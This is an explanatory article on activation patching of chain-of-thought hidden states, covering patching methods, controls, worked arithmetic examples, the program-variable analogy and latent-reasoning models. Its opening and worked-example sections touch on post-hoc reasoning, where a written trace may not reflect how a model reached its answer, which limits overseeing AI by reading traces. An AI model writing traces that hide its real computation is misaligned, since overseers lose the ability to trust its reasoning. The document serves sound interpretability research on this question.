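# Patching the hidden states of chain-of-thought tokens to trace intermediate results

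## How hidden states in a reasoning trace are patched, and what a changed answer means

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the steps that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Many models solve multi-step problems far better when they write these steps. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. The model was 84.6% accurate when asked for step-by-step reasoning and 8.7% accurate when asked for the answer alone. The trace is also the part of the model's work that people can read, and proposals to oversee AI systems by reading their traces depend on a link between the written steps and the answer. That link may be missing, because a model can reach an answer internally and then write steps that fit it. Researchers call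 this post-hoc reasoning, and the trace may look the same whether or not it happened.

Activation patching is an experimental method for telling these cases apart. A model computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every token at every layer. The experimenter saves some of these vectors during one run (the source run), uses them to replace vectors in another run (the receiving run), and lets the model continue. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If vectors from the Louvre run shift the prediction in the Colosseum run from "Rome" towards "Paris", then those vectors carry the landmark's identity and the rest of the network uses it. In a reasoning trace, the vectors belong to a written step such as "B=5", and the experimenter checks whether the later steps and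 final answer change to match the value from the source run.

### How a transformer writes a trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ for the embedding. Mehrafarin and colleagues give each layer's work as two additions:

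$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

Norm rescales a vector, and the MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Only attention (Attn) brings in information from other positions. Layer $l$ computes a key and a value for each position. It also computes a query for the newest position, compares it with the keys of all positions so far, and adds a weighted mix of their values to the newest position's state. The model keeps old keys and values in memory, so every later token can attend to a token written early in the trace. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) writes the keys of layer $l$ as $K^{l} = W_k^{l} X^{l-1}$, and the values likewise, where $X^{l-1}$ holds the states one layer below. This one-layer offset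 determines what a patch can affect.

After the top layer, the model converts the newest state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the input, and starts again at the bottom layer.

A written step can therefore affect the answer by two routes. In the text route, the symbol "5" goes back in as input and is processed afresh from the first layer. This route carries only one token at a time, but every layer can work on it. In the stored-state route, later tokens attend to the keys and values at and around the position of "5". These vectors can hold much more than the symbol, such as the fact that 5 belongs to B, that it came from 2+3, or perhaps a result the model has not written yet. But their information only moves upwards, so a state at layer 20 can influence later positions only at layer 21 and above. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues from this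 that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written trace, which then serves as working memory. The argument doesn't cover problems short enough to fit inside one pass through the layers, and many of the problems in patching experiments are short.

In an ordinary run the two routes always agree, because the tokens up to a position fully determine the vectors there. In this sense, *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as the state that one cycle of generation passes to the next. A text edit that changes a written digit also keeps the routes in agreement, since the model recomputes its vectors from the new digit. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) changed a written carry from 2 to 4 in a multiplication, and the model then wrote 8493*7=59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry required. Such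 an edit cannot separate the effect of the digit from the effect of what the layers compute from it. A patch can separate them because it changes the vectors above the "5" while leaving the "5" in the text.

### The patching operation

For layer $l$ and position $i$, the patch is a single replacement:

$$h_{i,\ \mathrm{receiving}}^{(l)} \leftarrow h_{i,\ \mathrm{source}}^{(l)}$$

The layers above $l$ then process the new state as usual, and later tokens attend to what those layers produce. Experimenters often patch several neighbouring tokens or layers at once, and they can copy a state from one token position to a different one.

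The patch leaves the written token and all earlier positions unchanged. At position $i$, the keys and values of layers 1 to $l$ also stay the same, because the model computed them from states below the patch. Later tokens that attend to position $i$ therefore get the old step in the lower layers and the new step in the upper ones.

Patching at layer 0 replaces the embedding, which amounts to swapping the token. At layer 1 or 2, only the lowest keys and values still belong to the old token. A changed answer after such a patch is little more informative than one after a text edit. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) patched written steps in lookup puzzles. They acknowledge this overlap with text edits, so their main result uses layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, although layer 4 gave a slightly larger effect.

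**Late layers.** Patching a late layer can give a false negative, because later tokens can still read the old value from the unpatched keys and values in lower layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models for the capital of Italy while replacing the states at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the lower layers were patched, but "Rome" when the patch was in roughly the top third. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the effect of a patch disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and by layers 12 to 16 of 28 in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. *Patchscopes* (2024) reports the same pattern for two-step factual questions, where patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best. It explains that later patches fail because the model has already processed the relevant words and copied the result onward.

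How late a layer can be patched and still change the answer depends on the task. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers at earlier tokens of GSM8K problems in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the change at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top, though they used only ten examples. For one-digit sums in Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could freeze the states of earlier tokens from about the middle of the network upwards without loss, but replacing those states with noise was harmless only in the top 10% of layers. The two results are consistent if the upper layers add nothing new to the earlier tokens' states but the current token still attends to them there. In that case, a fairly late patch could still change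 an arithmetic answer, so a layer limit found for country capitals would need to be tested on sums before being applied to them.

The discussion so far assumes that the patched position is some way before the answer. A patch at the last position before the model starts writing behaves differently, because the model uses that state directly to predict the next token. At the final layer, the patch can directly change only that token. No later layers compute keys or values from the patched state, so any further effect has to come through the generated text. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Mehrafarin and colleagues got their highest success rate for last-position patches, 35.3%, at this layer.

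### A worked example

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, built small chains of equations that suit an illustration. Suppose the receiving run has the problem "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and the source run has the same problem with B=3+4. The traces, slightly shortened, are:

```
Source run:      B=3+4, B=7, A=1+7, A=8
Receiving run:   B=2+3, B=5, A=1+5, A=6
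```

The experimenter copies the middle-layer hidden state at the "7" of "B=7" to the "5" of "B=5" in the receiving run. If that run uses the patched value, it should add 1 to 7, so the counterfactual answer is 8.

In the first case, held text, the experimenter supplies the text ", A=1+5, A=" and the model chooses only the last digit. The patch can't change the supplied text, so it can affect that digit only through stored vectors.

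An answer of 8 would then be strong evidence that the value 7 had passed from the patched state to the answer, even though the trace contains "1+5". However, the source run's final answer is also 8, so the patched state might have carried that answer instead of the 7. Changing the source problem to A=2+B removes this ambiguity, because the patched run would then give 9 if the state carried the source run's answer, but still 8 if it carried the 7.

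An answer of 6 doesn't show that "B=5" was useless. The patched position may not be one the model uses, the layer may have been too late, or the model may have taken its 5 from "A=1+5", where the held text repeats the old value right before the answer. Kudo and colleagues found this preference for recent text in Qwen2.5-7B. Their patches worked when the patched state was in the same equation as the predicted token, or in the last equation to state the information that token needed. Given that pattern, 6 is the expected result here. A fairer test of "B=5" would be to hold the text only up to "A=1+" and check whether the next digit becomes 7.

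The general problem is redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda compare it to an OR gate, because changing one of two components has no effect if the other can still supply the result. They also describe backup components that become active when an experimenter disables the usual one. Null results from patching should therefore be stated cautiously. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that moving short spans of hidden states between addition traces did not support a simple account of how models handle carries, but notes that this does not show the carry is absent from the network.

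If the answer changes to a digit other than 8, such as 3, the patch disturbed the computation, but the change does not show that the model used the 7. A final answer of 7 would be an in-between case, in which the value arrived but the addition did not happen. Studies that count every changed answer as a success don't distinguish disturbed computations from ones that used the patched value. The stricter criterion is to count only changes to the counterfactual answer, chosen before the experiment. Even this needs a baseline when answers are single digits, because a disturbed model will sometimes output 8 by chance.

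Now let the model write its own words after the patch, which is free continuation. The intermediate text becomes part of the evidence:

- "A=1+7, A=8": the patched state changed the next written step. From there the new "7" in the text could account for the 8, so this outcome does not show that any stored vector reached the answer directly.
- "A=1+5, A=8": the answer followed a value that the continuation never states. For anyone who relies on reading traces this is the worrying case.
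- "A=1+7, A=6": the written step followed the patch while the answer came from somewhere else, possibly from the untouched "2+3".
- "A=1+5, A=6": no visible effect, with the same doubts as a 6 under held text.

Scoring only the final answer treats the first two lines as the same result. Letting the model continue freely causes another problem in longer traces, because it can recompute B from "2+3" a few sentences later and return to 6 even after the patch has changed a step.

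Which design is better depends on the purpose. Kudo and colleagues kept the text fixed, which isolates the effect of the stored hidden states, but the model must then continue from a context in which the words and the vectors contradict each other. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane let the model continue freely, which is closer to how a trace normally unfolds but shows only that a step matters, not by which route it affects the answer.

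### Three kinds of transfer

The example moves a state between two versions of one problem. The two runs differ in a known value, so the experimenter can predict the exact counterfactual answer. This kind of patch can reveal only what differs between the runs. If B=5 in one run and B=7 in the other, it can show where the model stores B's value, but not what both runs share, such as the plan to work out B before A.

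Mehrafarin and colleagues instead moved states from a reasoning run into a direct-answer run, in which the instructions told the model to give the answer without steps. Both runs had the same question. The experimenters took the state of a single trace token and put it at the last position of the direct-answer prompt,

$$h_{-1,\ \mathrm{direct}}^{(l)} \leftarrow h_{i,\ \mathrm{trace}}^{(l)}$$

and the model then wrote freely. Success here means the correct answer, since there is no counterfactual one. It shows that the state is enough to get the model to the solution, either because it holds part of the solution or because it sets off useful writing. It does not show that the original trace depended on that state. Most single states fall short: in a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*,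 found that on average 17% of trace states led to the right answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the hidden states at the positions of the written reasoning steps, at chosen layers, with states from a run without reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the replaced states to reach it. If the answer changes, either the model needed them or the inserted states disrupted its computation.

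Heimersheim and Nanda describe the underlying difference as one between sufficiency and necessity. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the patched states are sufficient for it in that setting, while a patch that breaks a behaviour shows that the states it removed were necessary. Neither finding implies the other, which is one reason experiments on the same kind of trace can seem to conflict.

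### Why a probe is not enough

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a value from hidden states, is another way to look for intermediate results and takes less computation than patching. Kudo and colleagues looked for the digit assigned to B by training probes of the form $\arg\max\,(W h + b)$, one for each variable, token position and layer. High accuracy shows that a linear map can extract the value from the hidden states, but the rest of the network may not use it.

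In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, probes could read B's value from the problem statement, before the trace began, with 50.5% accuracy, compared with only 17.9% for A, which takes two additions. But the model seems to have made little use of this partial information about B when writing the trace. Patching the equation "B=2+3" in the problem statement hardly ever changed the "5" that the model later wrote, while patching the same equation inside the trace did change it. The probe results alone could suggest that the model had often worked out B in advance and that "B=5" merely reported the result. The patching result is not universal, since some models outside the Qwen family showed a weak dependence on the problem statement.

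A failed probe is inconclusive as well, since the model may encode the value in a form that no linear map can read.

### Control patches

Patching is imprecise because a hidden state carries many pieces of information at once, which Kudo and colleagues note as a limit of their method. A state from another context may also give the upper layers inputs they rarely receive, and the answer can change for that reason alone. A patch can also change how the model computes, not just the value it computes with. Control patches measure how much of the change in the answer comes from the disturbance itself.

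One common control uses random vectors. Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 patches that had produced correct answers and swapped each source state $h$ for a noisier one:

$$h' = c\,h + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\|h\|\,r$$

Here $r$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $h$, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The length of the vector stays the same. At $c = 0.5$, 67.0% of the patches still succeeded. At $c = 0$, where only noise remains, 20.7% did, so about a fifth of the successes did not need the content of the source state. One plausible reason is that disturbing the hidden state at the last prompt position is sometimes enough to make the model start working through the problem instead of answering directly as instructed.

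*Bypassing the Rationale* includes a similar random-noise placebo. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that, on 32 word problems, random activations did not reproduce the effect of targeted patches.

Noise is a weak control, though. Random vectors differ from anything the upper layers normally receive, so their failure shows that a patch needs a realistic state but does not show whether it needs this particular value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a run push a model outside its normal behaviour and make the conclusions unreliable. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran stricter tests with real hidden states. When they put the same source states at random positions outside the written steps, the answer flipped to the predicted one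 in 8.9% to 12.5% of cases, compared with more than three quarters at the step itself. They also patched in states from an unrelated puzzle, for a name that did not occur in the current one. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so the main effect probably doesn't come from the model simply repeating whatever name is patched in.

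## Do written steps act like variables in a computer program?

The prediction of 8 in the worked example depends on the step "B=5" working like a line of code. In a program, that line stores the number 5 under the name B. When a later line computes A = 1 + B, the computer fetches the current value of B, so if someone has overwritten B with 7, A becomes 8. The computer doesn't check the 7 against the line that first defined B, and it has no second copy of B to use instead.

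Zhu and colleagues proposed that the tokens of a reasoning trace work much like variables in a computer program. They claim that the trace stores intermediate values and that later steps depend on them. Their stronger claim is that if an experimenter replaces one value in the trace, the later steps and the final answer should change to whatever a program would produce from the new value. This is easy to check for arithmetic, because the experimenter can write the program, run it with the altered value and compare its output with the model's. Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, take the comparison literally and define a programming language for traces, in which reasoning steps are random variables and the answer is the program's output.

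### An early test on word problems

Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, made an early version of this comparison using causal abstraction. This method starts from a simple causal model, a diagram of quantities with arrows showing which quantities determine others. For a problem about picking raspberries, the quantities might be the number of clusters, the fruit per cluster, the fruit in all clusters and the total. The diagram is a causal abstraction of the language model if each quantity has a counterpart in the language model, and changing the counterpart affects the language model's output in the same way that changing the quantity affects the diagram's.

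For a quantity $c$ in the causal model $C$ and a location $n$ in the language model, the condition is

$$C_{c \leftarrow i'}(i) = \mathrm{LLM}_{n \leftarrow D_{i'}}(D_i)$$

for every pair of inputs $i$ and $i'$. On the left, the causal model gets input $i$, but with $c$ set to the value it would have under $i'$. On the right, the language model gets the same input $i$ (as embeddings $D_i$), but location $n$ takes the state it would have under $i'$. The right-hand side is activation patching, and the left-hand side supplies the counterfactual answer. Researchers call a patch of this kind an interchange intervention.

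Tan could not patch hidden states because the public had no access to them in the three models studied (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Google's PaLM Bison). Tan edited text instead. This also avoided the search for the right location, the most laborious part of the method, since readers can see which number in a written trace stands for which quantity.

From 100 random GSM8K problems, Tan kept the 27 for which all three models had written a fully correct trace. To test an intermediate value, Tan replaced its first occurrence with another number, cut the trace at the end of that sentence and let the model finish. In the raspberry problem, PaLM Bison had written that 6 clusters of 20 make 120 berries and that another 67 bring the total to 187. When Tan changed the 120 to 206, PaLM Bison continued with 206+67=273, as the causal model predicts. For numbers given in the question, Tan edited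 the question itself. Each model was tested on more than 1,300 edits. The last two columns below give the average share of edits after which the model reached the predicted answer.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy with a trace | Edits to the question | Edits to intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 65.9% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Command | 31.7% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

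All three models used their written numbers much of the time, since the last column would be close to zero if the traces had no influence. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate of the three and adapted best to altered questions, yet it followed altered intermediate values least often. An altered question is still a consistent problem, whereas an altered trace contains a false statement such as "6 * 20 = 206". Unlike a program, GPT-3.5 often continued as though the false value weren't there, and sometimes it wrote that there had been a mistake and restored the right number. Tan infers that GPT-3.5 could get the correct value internally, without depending on the written token. The choice of problems may have favoured this outcome, since a strong model can probably redo a step easily in a problem that all three models solve without error.

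### Long multiplication and paths through a grid

Zhu and colleagues chose calculations that are harder to redo. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to multiply digit by digit. Separately, they trained it to find the path through a grid of numbers that collects the largest sum while moving only right or down. In the grid task, the trace lists the best total for reaching each cell,

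$$T_{i,j} = \max(T_{i-1,j},\ T_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}$$

where $W_{i,j}$ is the number in the cell, and the last total is the answer. When the researchers trained the model to answer directly, it began to struggle with products of two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With a trace, it was almost always right on multiplication.

To find out which parts of the trace matter, they trained the model on multiplication traces without words such as "Calculate", "digit" and "carry", leaving only numbers and symbols. Accuracy hardly changed, so numbers and symbols are enough for a model trained on them. This doesn't mean that a model trained on full traces ignores the words, because the researchers didn't delete words from such a model's traces.

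Next they changed the form of the numbers. They replaced each digit-by-digit multiplication step, or each grid total, with a single latent token, which is an input vector that stands for a whole number without spelling it out. The vector has ten entries for every digit, all zero except for one 1 that marks the digit's value. For a number $N$, where $k$ counts digits from the right starting at 0 and $x$ is a possible digit,

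$$l_{10k+x} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lfloor N/10^k \rfloor \bmod 10 = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A multiplication step has a result digit and a carry, so its vector has 20 entries, ten for each. For "digit 5, carry 6", the 1s are at entries 5 and 16. One added linear layer turns this vector into an input embedding, and another predicts the next such vector from the model's last hidden state. Accuracy stayed almost the same on multiplication. On grids, where the totals are larger numbers, it fell by 9% for the 4×5 size. The tokens can thus hold a value without its usual digits, although the researchers designed this encoding and trained the model to produce it.

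Neither change shows that the model uses a particular value in a particular trace. For that, the researchers took traces that the trained model had written for four-digit multiplications and 4×4 grids, and replaced one number in each with a random number of the same length. Numbers of two or more digits kept their first digit. The researchers deleted everything after the replaced number, let the model write the rest, and counted a success if the output matched their simulation. The altered carry in 8493×7, mentioned earlier, works out like this in their trace format:

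```
Original trace                 After the edit
3*7=21, digit 1, carry 2       3*7=21, digit 1, carry 4
9*7=63, digit 5, carry 6       9*7=63, digit 7, carry 6
4*7=28, digit 4, carry 3       4*7=28, digit 4, carry 3
8*7=56, digit 9, carry 5       8*7=56, digit 9, carry 5
Result of 8493*7=59451         Result of 8493*7=59471
```

In the second line, the original calculation adds 63 and 2 to get 65, and the altered one adds 63 and 4 to get 67. Both leave a carry of 6, so only the tens digit of the result differs. The correct carry can be read from "3*7=21" on the same line as the edit, but the model used the 4 anyway, as a program would.

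For multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 edits succeeded, or 74%, and the rate for grids was clearly higher. The 74% averages over very different edits, from digits and carries to partial products in the final sum and even the final result, where the model only has to copy the new number. In grids, the maximum discards many values, so some edits don't change the answer. One of the 5×5 grids in the paper has 163 as the total for the top right cell and 498 as its answer. Changing the 163 to 187 raises the total below it from 190 to 214, but the cell below that takes its value from its left-hand neighbour, 342, so the answer is still 498. A model that ignored such an edit would also match the simulation.

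About half of the 2,616 multiplication failures (1,291) were what the researchers call shortcut errors, which usually involve multiplying by 0 or 1. In their example, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967×1000. The next digit changed correctly, but the model then wrote the product as though the carry had not changed. If the altered carry came from the units column, a program would have produced 8,057,000. The model had apparently learned to copy the other number when multiplying by 1 instead of assembling the digits it had just written. In another 767 failures it added the partial products incorrectly, and in 496 it wrote a partial product that conflicted with the digits it had written.

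These experiments replace written values or change the form in which values enter the model as input. They do not patch hidden states, so they do not show which hidden states carry a value, at which layers, or whether the final answer depends on those states directly or only through later text. An edit also tests what the model does when the trace contradicts itself. In an ordinary run, the model might work out the carry from "3*7=21" without using the written "carry 2", and the trace would look the same.

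### Swapping hidden states in a model that reasons without words

Latent-reasoning models offer a more direct test, because they have no written steps to edit. After reading the question, such a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times before it writes an answer. Each of these vectors is a latent step. Most of the research uses Coconut or CODI. Coconut training gradually replaces written steps with latent ones. CODI trains one network both as a teacher that writes its steps and as a student that uses a fixed number of latent steps. It pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer to match the teacher's. Neither design prescribes how a latent step should encode a number, unlike the latent tokens for multiplication.

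Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a CODI model with only three layers and six latent steps on chains of arithmetic modulo 50, which means keeping the remainder after division by 50. Their main case has three inputs:

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The answer is $s_3$, and $s_2$ is the intermediate value. They paired problems that share $x_3$ but differ in $s_2$. For example, with inputs 3, 4 and 5, $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 16, while with inputs 2, 4 and 5, $s_2$ is 9 and the answer is 46. They then replaced the hidden state at one position in the first problem with the state at the same position in the second. If that state works like a variable holding $s_2$, the answer should change from 16 to 46.

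The swap at the marker that opens the latent phase changed the answer in 98.7% of cases, and in 90.1% it gave exactly the other problem's answer. The rate of exact flips fell to 80.1% at the first latent step and 71.5% at the second. A swap at the third step still affected about half of the answers. The flip rate was 0.5% at the fifth step and zero at the sixth and last. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also describes early latent vectors as "critical causal hubs".

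As in the worked example with B=5, the swapped state could have carried the source run's finished answer, 46, rather than the 9. Another of Liang and Pan's experiments makes that unlikely. When they corrupted $x_3$ in the input and then restored the original hidden states at the latent steps, the model never recovered the right answer. If those states had held the finished answer, restoring them should have helped. The model seems to use $x_3$ only at the position just before the answer. Still, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once, such as the value and how far the computation has progressed.

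Linear probes could still read $s_2$ from all six latent steps, even though the effect had disappeared by the last step. In an experiment that helps explain this, the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the two markers and all the latent steps, which cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time.

| Position | Swap gives the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position unblocked |
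|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

Swapping the start marker has the largest effect, although the answer position can get almost nothing from it directly. The swap works because the latent steps after it take over the new value. By contrast, step 5 holds enough to give the right answer in nearly half of cases when the other positions are blocked, but swapping it makes almost no difference when they are open, probably because steps 1 to 4 still hold the old value. Liang and Pan conclude that the later steps are no longer the main route to the answer, which fits both columns.

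Changing the hidden state while keeping the input the same moved most answers to the predicted number, which is the closest match so far to overwriting a variable. But $s_2$ is already present at the start marker, before the first latent step, so in this short problem the latent steps mostly keep a value that the model computed while processing the question. The model is also tiny, was trained only for this task, and writes no words, so the finding does not show where a large model keeps the values in a written trace.

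### Where the analogy breaks

The program analogy fits best when a value takes a lot of computation to recompute and the model has practised the trace format, as with most carries in long multiplication. A trace can also contain variables that hardly matter, like the carries in a multiplication by 1. Latent steps can be unnecessary for an entire task. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all latent steps from small CODI models. Accuracy dropped from 41.8% to 25.6% on GSM8K but stayed at 80.0% on puzzles about following links in a graph. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between unrelated multiple-choice questions. Swapping written traces changed 53% to 75% of the answers, depending on the model, while swapping Coconut's latent steps changed only 8% to 23%. Neither study predicted what the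 new answer should be, so the results show how much the steps matter but not whether they act as variables.

The caution about probes applies to latent steps too. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports a regular cycle in CODI, in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps compute with them. Aswal and colleagues found similar alternation in models trained without CODI's method. One of these, which used learned filler tokens in place of fed-back hidden states, yielded correct intermediate numbers even more often than CODI did. They argue that the readable pattern therefore can't explain CODI's arithmetic, though they don't deny that CODI uses its latent steps for it, since removing those steps hurts performance.

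Written reasoning steps also depend on each other differently from latent ones. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered one step at a time and measured the effect on later steps. On GSM8K, a written step mostly influenced the step right after it, much as each line of a simple program uses the result of the line before. Latent steps often bypassed the steps right after them and influenced the last steps directly.

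A more basic difference is that a model can have several copies of a value, or several ways of computing it. GPT-3.5 could restore 120 from "6 * 20", and the CODI model had $s_2$ in six places. Even long multiplication contains duplicates, since the trace for 8493×8877 works out 8493×7 once for the units and again for the tens. The carry edit would change the first result to 59471 but leave the second at 594510. A program would add both as they stand, raising the final product by 20, from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381. A language model might not do the same, because it can attend to either copy, or to the original numbers.

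*State over Tokens* raises a different concern, that written values may not mean what they appear to mean. It describes a function that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) but adds 10 to each before writing it down and subtracts 10 before using it. The function would work correctly, but its written list of 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 would mislead anyone else. Overwriting can expose such a code, because predictions that take the numbers at face value would fail. In multiplication these predictions mostly succeeded, so the digits there seem to have their normal meaning. The same paper notes that a function could compute two numbers per call and write down only the second, so the trace would omit a value that the calculation needed.

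How much a model can leave unwritten depends on how much computation fits between two tokens. A programmer can put an expression of any length on one line, but a transformer has only one pass through its layers for each token. Zhu and colleagues tested this limit by merging neighbouring latent tokens in the 5×5 grid task, so that the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between tokens. The model still handled values of one or two digits, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger values. Linear probes could read the next value only from about layer 20 upwards. Few layers remain after that to use the value, which may be why feeding it back in as a token helps.

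Liang and Pan found a similar limit with longer chains. When a chain had four or more steps, their CODI model usually kept only the last one or two intermediate values in readable form. That can be enough modulo 50, because many multiplications erase information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible results. Modulo a prime such as 41, multiplying by a nonzero number never erases information, so the model has to keep track of the full effect of every earlier step. In tests on chains of up to 32 inputs, CODI's accuracy was 44.0% for modulus 50 but only 8.7% for modulus 41. A model of the same size that wrote out every value scored 100% on both, but only 28.7% for the prime 43.

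## Chains of small equations: when each value appears and which step it depends on

Liang and Pan's swaps overwrote a value in a three-layer model that writes no steps. An ordinary language model can attend to the question as well as the trace, and it may already have worked out the answer while reading. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked whether models reach the answer before the trace begins or while they write it. They published the study in March 2026 under a title that gives their conclusion, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They used linear probes to track when each value becomes readable, and activation patching to test which equations each written digit depends on.

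### The problems

Each problem consists of two or three equations, and the task is to find the value of one variable. The examples below use only A, B, C and addition, but the real problems use random letters and include subtraction. Every value is a single digit.

There are five levels. Level 1 needs one operation, levels 2 to 4 need two, and level 5 needs three. In level 2 the equations come in a convenient order, so a model could compute each value as it reads. In the other levels the first equation refers to a variable whose value comes later. Level 4 is level 3 with a distractor, an extra equation that the answer doesn't need. Most of the analysis concerns level 3, which looks like this in full:

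```
Question:   A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?

Trace:      A=1+B     (copied from the question)
            B=2+3     (copied from the question)
            B=5
            A=1+B
            A=1+5
            A=6
```

The worked example shortens this trace. The full trace repeats "B=2+3" from the question, which matters for the patching results. Its layout comes from the prompt, which begins with three solved examples of the same level.

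Kudo and colleagues tested nine open models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Eight of them solved at least 98% of the problems at every level. The smallest, Llama3.2-3B, solved 93% at level 3 and 38% at level 5.

### When each value becomes readable

The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of level, position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No sum in the training problems appears in the test problems, so a probe can't succeed by memorising that 2+3 makes 5.

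They count positions from the start of the trace, so positions in the question are negative. A variable $v$ counts as computed at the first position $t$ where the best layer's probe is more than 90% accurate:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \mid \max_l\ \mathrm{acc}(t, l, v) > 0.9\,\}$$

The next table gives the highest accuracy that any probe reached within the question, before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything.

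| Level | Example | Final answer | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | 35.8% | B: 100% |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | 21.6% | A: 49.2% |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | 17.9% | B: 50.5% |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | 17.2% | B: 47.7%, C: 43.7% |
| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | 18.1% | B: 22.6%, C: 50.6% |

Before the trace, only the B of level 1, which the question states, passes 90%. A sum of two given digits reaches 44% to 51%, and a value that depends on another sum reaches 17% to 23%. The order of the equations makes little difference, as levels 2 and 3 show.

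The 17.9% for the final answer of level 3 probably means that the probes found nothing. Five of the nine models have exactly the same score, 17.8%, most likely because about 17.8% of the test problems share the most common answer and the probes predicted it every time. This would explain why the scores are above the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common digits.

During the trace, accuracy for this answer rises to 97.4% in one of the paper's tables and 100% in another. Such high accuracy is almost unavoidable, because the model's hidden state has to favour the token "6" just before the model writes it. Since the model is nearly always right, a linear probe should be able to read the correct digit there. The timing is more informative. For every value the answer requires, except the B that level 1 states outright, probe accuracy first passes 90% in the equation that writes the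 value down, usually a few tokens before the digit. Only one addition is left once the trace contains "B=5", yet no probe reads A with 90% accuracy until the final equation, "A=6". Thresholds of 85% and 95% gave much the same results.

### What the half-readable values mean

In level 4, the answer doesn't depend on the distractor, C, which never appears in the trace. C is therefore a useful check on whether the 50% for B means that the model prepares B in advance. The table compares the models' highest probe accuracy before the trace.

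| Model | Level 3: final answer A | Level 3: sub-answer B | Level 4: sub-answer B | Level 4: distractor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 50.5% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.8% | 50.5% | 44.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8% | 67.4% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.6% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 47.8% |
| Yi1.5-9B | 17.8% | 36.9% | 43.5% | 36.7% |
| Yi1.5-34B | 22.4% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 27.9% |
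| Llama3.1-8B | 26.0% | 29.6% | 27.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.8% | 33.2% | 29.1% | 18.3% |
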